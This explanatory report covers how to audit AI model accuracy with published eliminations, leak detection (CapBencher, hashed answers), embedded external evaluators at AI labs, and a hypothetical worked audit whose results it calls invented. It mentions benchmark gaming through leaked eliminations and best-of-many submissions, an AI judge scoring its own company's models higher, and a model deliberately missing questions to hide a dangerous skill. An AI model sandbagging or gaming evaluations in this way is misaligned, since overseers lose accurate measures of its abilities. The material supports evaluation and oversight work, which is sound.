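Leaked eliminations reveal little about the answers, but they can make the accuracy estimate far too high. Suppose a model has memorised every published elimination and knows nothing else. It guesses among the other three options and is right a third of the time. Because it never chooses an eliminated option, it has no hits and its estimated accuracy is 100%. With 300 questions, even the exact 95% interval starts at 96.3%, so the evaluator would be confident in the wrong estimate. The upper bound on accuracy still holds,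 but at 100% it is uninformative.

More often, a model will have learned only some of the eliminations. If it knows them for a share c of the questions and would otherwise have accuracy A, the estimate is on average

A + c(1 − A)

If a model with 60% accuracy learns half of the eliminations, its estimated accuracy rises to 80%. Its real accuracy rises only to about 62%, assuming it picks at random among the other options whenever it would have chosen an eliminated one.

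An accidental leak might not have this effect. If a training file presents the eliminated option as the answer, the model may learn to choose it. It would then get a hit on nearly every question and an estimate close to −200%, which would be obvious. But a developer who wants a high score only has to train the model to avoid the listed options.

Evaluators should draw each question's published elimination once and never change it, even after a leak. Old releases remain available, and three different eliminations identify the answer to a four-option question. If the elimination is redrawn for every release, the first release rules out one wrong option, each later release has a 2/3 chance of ruling out a second, and once two are gone each further release has a 1/3 chance of ruling out the last. Exposing the answer takes 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 releases on average, but 22% of questions are fully exposed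 after three releases and 62% after five. With ten options the average is about 25 releases.

### How much leaks have inflated scores

The available measurements concern leaked answers, not eliminations, and they vary widely. The largest effects come from deliberate leaks. *CleanScore* (2026) trained four models on benchmark questions and measured an average gain of 25 percentage points on the wording used in training. The gain was 19 points on paraphrases the models had not seen, so rewording a leaked question removes only about a quarter of the benefit.

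Gaps between scores on public and private questions are usually smaller. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools on 500 public and 500 private tasks. Scores on the public half were up to 9.6 points higher, and only one of the 20 models did better on the private half. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a leak, since the two halves may differ in other ways. *GIM* (2026) made a similar comparison for 47 model configurations and found no visible inflation. Ability on its public and private questions correlated at about 0.97.

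A leak can be well documented even when its effect on scores is unknown. OpenAI found in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some of the benchmark's 500 programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

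Models that can search the web can benefit from a leak without having memorised the leaked material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested search agents on six medical benchmarks and found that leaked material inflated scores by up to 4%. Their main agent found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. When it did, the share of correct predictions rose from 19% to 79% by the next step.

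Leaked questions can raise a strong model's accuracy less than a weak model's. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without. Leaked eliminations can likewise inflate an accuracy estimate by no more than the model's error rate.

Reshuffling the options before each test would stop a model from relying on a memorised letter, but it wouldn't help if the model had learned the text of the eliminated option. When a website listed the options in a different order, Wang and colleagues saw the agent sometimes choose the wrong letter at first, but it corrected itself after a step or two.

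An inflation of 4 points would be hard to notice in an evaluation by eliminations. In the running example of 300 questions and a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is larger than that, at 4.3 points.

### CapBencher: a ceiling on honest scores

*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) offers a way to publish a benchmark so that a high enough score reveals a leak. The three first presented the idea at a 2025 workshop as *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* One of them, Takashi Ishida, also worked on the elimination method with Yin.

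The benchmark's creator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishes one of them at random. For example, a question might ask for 3 times 6, plus or minus 1 at random. Both 17 and 19 are acceptable, but only one is published. A model that solves every such problem without having seen the published answers will match them about half the time. With L equally likely answers per question, such a model's expected score is capped at 1/L. A model that scores significantly above the cap has probably learned the published answers. On 300 questions with a 50% cap, a score of about 55% would be enough to suspect this.

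Ishida and colleagues tested the alarm by training open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on capped benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and code. The models' scores rose above the cap and stayed there as training continued, and larger models exceeded it after fewer passes through the data. The alarm also worked when models were trained on the English version of a benchmark and tested in another language, though detection was easier for similar languages, according to the 2025 slides.

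Another experiment simulated a private leaderboard. A program repeatedly merged three models and received only each merged model's overall score on a capped set of school mathematics problems. The original models scored between 39.9% and 41.0%. The best merged model scored 56.5%, above the 50% cap, although the program never had access to the published answers. Yin and colleagues used eliminations in a similar feedback loop to search for good agent designs. A long enough search could find a system that scores well just by avoiding the eliminated options.

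#### What the cap costs

Capping makes scores noisier. Ishida and colleagues can convert a capped score back into an unbiased estimate of the original accuracy, and they found that models kept nearly the same ranking. But the standard deviation of the estimate rose from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points on the school mathematics problems, and from 0.3 to 1.2 on MMLU, which has four options. For a model with 80% accuracy, uniform eliminations would raise the standard deviation on MMLU only to about 0.6 points.

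The alarm also misses smaller leaks. A model that can solve 80% of the mathematics problems scores about 40% under a 50% cap. Its score would pass the cap only if it memorised the published answers to more than a sixth of the questions. A model that can solve 40% would have to memorise more than a third. Lowering the cap to 25% makes leaks easier to detect but progress harder to measure. Ishida and colleagues also propose having a trusted auditor with limited access to the true answers look for leaks too small to push a score above the cap.

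For multiple-choice questions, the creator arranges the options in a circle and publishes one of the two neighbours of the correct option. If B is correct, the published label is A or C. Like an elimination, the label is always a wrong answer to the original question, but it reveals more. On a four-option question, anyone who sees A knows that the correct option is B or D, which is 1 bit of information, compared with 0.42 bits from an elimination. With ten options, the label still narrows the choice to two.

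#### Why eliminations give no such alarm

Under CapBencher, a model earns points by matching a random draw, which it can't predict from knowledge of the subject. With eliminations, it earns points by *not* matching the draw. A model that knows every correct answer does this automatically, so it can score 100% without having seen the eliminations. Its perfect score can't be distinguished from that of a model that has memorised them.

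An evaluator can't solve this by adding a cap, because CapBencher requires the benchmark's creator to know the correct answers. But if the eliminations were random, the evaluator can ask the model which option was eliminated. A model that can answer every question correctly but wasn't trained on the eliminations can only guess among the three wrong options, so it will pick the eliminated one about a third of the time. If a model names the eliminated option on 114 or more of 300 questions (38%), its training data probably included some of the eliminations. This test would nearly always detect a leak covering 15% of the questions, provided the model repeats what it has memorised.

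This check is extrapolated from CapBencher, whose experiments don't test it. It suits accidental leaks better than deliberate cheating, because a developer who trains a model to avoid the eliminated options can also train it not to name them. It also fails if experts chose which options to eliminate, because a model could often guess which option they found silliest without having seen the leak.

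### Hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing cryptographic hashes of the correct answers instead of the answers themselves. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. An evaluator can therefore hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash without seeing the correct answer. Bricman intended this for topics such as bioterrorism, where a public answer key would be dangerous.

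Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and hash their answers too. The auditor keeps only the questions with enough answers and matching hashes, then publishes them. The auditor never sees the answers in plain text.

The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because an attacker can hash every option and see which one matches. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash, which takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, an honest evaluator needs 5 hours to check a model's answers to 300 four-option questions, and an attacker needs at most 20 hours to recover the whole key. A slower hash would slow both by the same factor. Hashed eliminations would have the same problem.

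Hashmarks also need at least two experts who can answer the same question, and evaluators turn to eliminations when they can't find even one such expert. Hashing can still help keep an auditor honest. Before the test, the auditor can publish a single hash of the complete list of eliminations together with a long random password. Nobody can guess the whole list from the hash, and when the auditor later reveals the list and password, anyone can confirm that the list didn't change after the model answered.

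### Private test sets and trust

The usual way to prevent leaks is to publish neither the questions nor the answers. Outsiders then have to trust the organisation that holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines the risks when private companies curate hidden tests. One risk is a conflict of interest, for instance if a company both runs the test and sells services to the developers it ranks.

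According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems. Many contributing mathematicians didn't know this. According to a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material.

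Outsiders also can't check a secret answer key for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

Questions can leak during the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to its developer, who may log it. Chandran, Sitaram and colleagues, in *TRUCE*, propose ways to keep the test data hidden during evaluation. An auditor's access agreement may also restrict logging. Eliminations are less exposed because the evaluator never has to send them. A developer who logs the questions still has to find the answers, which is difficult if no expert knows them.

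*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of leak and argues that a private test set prevents only the direct kind, in which the questions themselves enter the training data. In the other four, the model has read the documents behind a question, learned how an event turned out, trained on many questions of the same pattern, or found the answer during the test. Questions that nobody has answered are safer from some of these leaks, since there may be no published answer to read.

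The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who has to know the answers | Whom outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published eliminations | nobody | the experts to eliminate only wrong options, and the developer not to train on the eliminations |
| CapBencher | the benchmark's creator | the creator for correct answers, and the developer where leaks are too small to pass the cap |
| Hashmarks | several experts per question | the experts for correct answers, and the developer to report the true score |
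| Private test set | the organiser, or nobody if it uses eliminations | the organiser for the whole result, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |

Even if a test set never leaks, its scores become less reliable when developers can submit as often as they like. If a developer changes one answer and the score drops, the new choice must be the eliminated option. Developers can also submit many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing a model. If 27 variants all had 80% accuracy and their errors in an evaluation with 300 eliminations were independent, the best would appear to have about 89% accuracy, compared with about 85% if an answer key were used. An evaluator should therefore limit the number of scored submissions.

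### Keeping a second set of eliminations

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the content of a benchmark private and making its design public, as the makers of the American SAT exam do. For eliminations, this would mean publishing how the evaluator recruited experts and drew the options, but not which options the experts struck out.

An evaluator who also wants a public benchmark can keep some of the data private. *Excess Separability* (2026) advises benchmark creators to reserve a random share of the questions at release for later audits. An evaluator who uses eliminations can instead reuse the same questions and collect a second, private elimination for each. The second elimination must be drawn independently of the first, so it will match the published one about a third of the time.

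A model that has memorised all the public eliminations and guesses among the other options would appear to have 100% accuracy on the public set but about 33% on the private one. If the 60% model had learned half of the public eliminations, it would appear to have 80% accuracy on the public set and 62% on the private one. With 300 questions, the standard error of that 18-point gap is about 7 points, so the evaluator would probably notice it. Detecting much smaller leaks would require more questions.

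## Practice: using eliminations in an external audit

An outside evaluator needs access to a model, a set of questions, a panel of specialists and the freedom to publish in order to run an audit with eliminations. AI developers began to offer some evaluators much closer access in late 2026. Their agreements with these evaluators mostly concern alignment and safeguards rather than accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the audit later in this section is hypothetical and its results are invented.

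### What outside evaluators can do

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had received "employee-like access". IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the terms in more detail. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

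Those removals can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They had the right to tell readers this, and they could also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

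OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one six-week pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can run some of its own evaluations on a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

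Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes its publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

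Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement, either to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It could therefore choose both the questions and the specialists, although it must protect trade secrets in anything it publishes. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

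An audit by eliminations would need fewer permissions than most current work. The specialists judge cases and answer options, so they don't need access to the developer's offices or its model. The auditor owns the questions and the eliminations, and needs only the model's answers from the developer. Less confidential material therefore has to be redacted, but a developer could still block publication if the model is unreleased. Before the test, the auditor should get the developer's agreement that the estimate, its interval and the underlying counts can be published whatever they turn out to be.

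### Screening answers to unsolved questions

The nearest existing practice comes from the UQ project, in which Nie and colleagues used AI validators to screen answers to 500 unsolved questions. Their main validator has three stages. The first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the real one. The second checks for factual and logical errors, and the third judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage involves three judgments, and an answer must pass all three to move on.

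Nie and colleagues tested this validator on about 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had the answer key. The percentages they report imply these counts:

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22 | 42 |
| Wrong answers | 49 | 383 |

About 10% of the answers the validator rejected were right. Rejecting answers at random would have been wrong 13% of the time, so the validator's rejections were only slightly more reliable than chance. The pass rate of 14.3% was close to the true accuracy of 12.9%, but only because the 49 wrong answers that passed roughly cancelled out the 42 right ones that failed. An auditor couldn't count on the errors cancelling out with other questions or models.

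On the unsolved questions, 75 answers (15%) from the best model, o3-pro, passed the validator. None of GPT-4o's did. At least one model's answer passed on 144 questions. By September 2025, human reviewers, including some of the people who had posted the questions, had checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10. They checked 46 of o3-pro's passing answers and accepted 4. If the validator never rejected a right answer, o3-pro's accuracy on the 500 questions would be between 0.8% and 6.6%, depending on how many of its 29 unchecked passing answers were right. But in the earlier test the validator rejected nearly two right answers for every one it passed, so o3-pro's accuracy could be above 6.6%.

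Nie and colleagues point out that wrong answers are overrepresented among those reviewed, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right. One common flaw was citing a reference that doesn't exist, which the validator missed but a specialist could catch by looking up the reference.

A more recent project, *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), relies on AI judgments throughout its main results. It gave seven models 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics and had four of those models review every solution, including their own. GPT-6-Astra did best, with an average of 14% of the problems judged solved, but the evaluators disagreed considerably, crediting it with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, gave the highest count. It also scored itself higher than the other evaluators did, and gave each of the five models from other companies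 the lowest score that model received. GPT-5.6-Sol may favour OpenAI's models, or they may write proofs in a style it can follow more easily. *OpenProblemBench* also reports that some failed attempts included checks that repeated the mathematical error they should have caught.

AI judges have particular trouble when they have no correct answer for comparison, which makes them a poor substitute for specialists in such cases. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested them on 4,530 answers about solar cells, using a database of measurements to determine which answers were right. Without the correct answers, the strongest judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, and two smaller judges accepted 53.9% and 72.3%.

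Mathematicians can sometimes do without judges. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects 200 research problems stated in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Of these problems, 85 already have a computer-verified solution.

### A worked audit

#### The claim and the sample size

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Eliminations suit this approach when the claim is about accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They can't help test whether training gave a model no incentive to subvert its developers, which is one of the claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI.

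Suppose a developer claims that its model identifies the cause in at least 70% of patients with unexplained swollen legs, choosing among heart, kidney, liver and thyroid disease. The auditor and the developer first agree on the model version, its settings and the type of patient. The auditor expects an accuracy of about 80% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This requires the following numbers of judgments:

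| Method | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminations alone | 861 | 2,705 |
| Random queries, using both "yes" and "no" answers | 530 | 1,353 |
| Direct checks of the model's answers | 246 | 246 |

The first row follows from the variance formula of Yin and colleagues. Collecting 861 eliminations under the specialist protocol takes about 1,150 queries, because a quarter of the answers are "yes" rather than eliminations. An auditor who also uses the "yes" answers can stop after 530 queries.

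Direct checks require the least expert work, and AI judges could reduce it further. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having an AI judge rate every answer and experts rate a random sample. Random sampling keeps the estimate valid even if the AI judge is bad, but a bad judge saves little work. If the AI ratings account for 70% of the variance in the experts' ratings, about 80 expert checks and 2,460 AI-rated answers can replace 246 expert checks. If they account for only 10%, the auditor needs at least 221 expert checks, however many answers the AI rates.

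In this audit, the auditor chooses random queries because the specialists should not know what the model answered. Planning for 600 queries instead of 530 allows for differences between specialists.

#### Questions and specialists

The auditor obtains 600 cases from hospitals that had no part in developing the model. A physician removes cases in which the swelling probably has a cause that isn't among the four options, such as a medicine. Each question asks for the underlying cause, so that only one option is correct.

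Software then draws one of the four options for each case. The auditor publishes a hash of the cases and draws, and the model answers every question once. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can log the questions, so the auditor shouldn't reuse them for that developer's next model. Truong and colleagues report a similar precaution at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which often keeps the data from its face recognition tests secret even after an evaluation has ended.

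The panel has ten specialists for each organ. The software sends each query to a random specialist in the relevant field, so each of the 40 receives about 15 cases. Each specialist sees the case and one option, and answers "yes", "no" or "I can't rule it out". They don't know which model or claim the auditor is testing, and they agree not to consult an AI model.

The auditor adds two sets of judgments to measure the specialists' errors:

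- 350 judgments on cases with a known diagnosis. In 200 of them the option shown is correct, and in 150 it is a mistake that the model made on that case.
- 300 judgments that complete a whole-panel check, in which one specialist from each field judges the same 100 cases from the main set.

The known cases look like all the others. They raise the share of queries that should get a "yes" from a quarter to about a third, so the auditor shouldn't tell the specialists what share to expect. The panel would make 1,250 judgments, or about 31 per specialist, which would take roughly 210 hours in total at ten minutes each.

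#### From the counts to an interval

Suppose the 600 main queries produce 142 "yes" answers, 446 "no" answers and 12 that the specialists couldn't settle. The number of "yes" answers is well within the expected range of 150 ± 21. The model was right on 115 of the 142 "yes" questions, or 81.0%. It chose the eliminated option on 30 of the 446 "no" questions, which gives an estimate of 79.8%. The two estimates are close, and the combined maximum-likelihood estimate is 80.4%.

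On the known cases, the specialists rejected 4 of the 200 correct options and confirmed 3 of the model's 150 mistakes. In the whole-panel check, 93 cases got exactly one "yes", 3 got none and 4 got two. These counts are consistent with the low error rates on the known cases, but the check can miss paired errors, since a case still gets exactly one "yes" if one specialist rejects the correct option and another confirms a wrong one.

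The interval grows as the auditor allows for each source of error in turn:

| The interval allows for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance in the draw of cases and options | 76% to 85% |
| Also differences between specialists | 75% to 85% |
| Also the 12 unsettled answers | 72% to 86% |
| Also wrong rejections and confirmations | 71% to 88% |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.01 between answers by the same specialist, which makes 600 queries worth about 526 independent ones.

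For the third row, suppose 5 of the 12 unsettled queries were about the model's own answer. In the worst case for the model, those 5 answers were wrong, and the other 7 queries were about correct options it had missed. In the best case, the 5 answers were right and the 7 options were wrong. The 12 queries are only 2% of the total, but they lower the bottom of the interval by more than three points. The auditor could narrow the range by sending these queries to other specialists in the same fields.

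The last row uses the 95% intervals for the two error rates, which are 0.5% to 5.0% for rejecting a correct option and 0.4% to 5.7% for confirming one of the model's mistakes. It assumes that specialists reject correct options equally often whether the model was right or wrong, and that the known cases are as hard as the rest. Because the row combines three 95% intervals, the guaranteed confidence is only about 85%. Using 98.3% intervals at each step would raise it to 95% but widen the range.

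The results narrowly support the claim of at least 70%. They would not support a claim of 75%, even though the best estimate is 80%. The auditor should publish all the counts with the interval, and state any access the developer refused and any redactions the developer made. The auditor could also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

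### Which errors threaten which claim

The developer in this example wanted to show that its model was competent, so the main risk was overestimating the model's accuracy. If a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous skill, the risk is underestimating it. The table shows what would happen on average, without correction, to a model that can answer 80% of sound four-option questions. The first six rows and the last four assume that the auditor relies on eliminations alone.

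| Failure | Model appears to have | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of eliminations strike out the correct option | 73% | lacks a dangerous skill |
| Experts choose tempting options and hit half of the model's mistakes | 70% | lacks a dangerous skill |
| 10% of questions have no correct option | 75% | lacks a dangerous skill |
| 10% of questions have two correct options | 79% | lacks a dangerous skill |
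| Model deliberately misses a quarter of the questions it could answer | 60% | lacks a dangerous skill |
| Experts choose absurd options and hit a sixth of the model's mistakes | 90% | competence |
| Specialists can't refute half of the model's mistakes | 90% | competence |
| Experts see the model's answer and are half as likely to strike it out when it is wrong | 90% | competence |
| Model has learned half of the eliminations from a leak | 90% | competence |
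| Developer tests 27 variants on 300 questions and reports the best | 89% | competence |

An answer key would not help with a model that answers badly on purpose, because its answers really are wrong. The other failures occur only with eliminations or affect them more strongly than they affect an answer key.

Careless specialists would therefore help a developer who wants to show that a model is harmless. Suppose a developer claims that its model correctly answers fewer than 75% of a set of questions on weapons chemistry, but the true figure is 80%. With four options per question, wrong eliminations at a rate of 3% would be enough to make the claim look true. With ten options, the same error rate would make the model's accuracy appear to be only 59%. For a claim like this, the auditor should choose the specialists without the developer's involvement, test them on questions with known answers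 and correct for the highest plausible error rate.

The auditor should then judge the claim by the upper end of the interval. If diagnosing swollen legs were a dangerous skill, the relevant figure from the worked audit would be 88%, so the developer could not use the results to show that the model's accuracy was below 85%.
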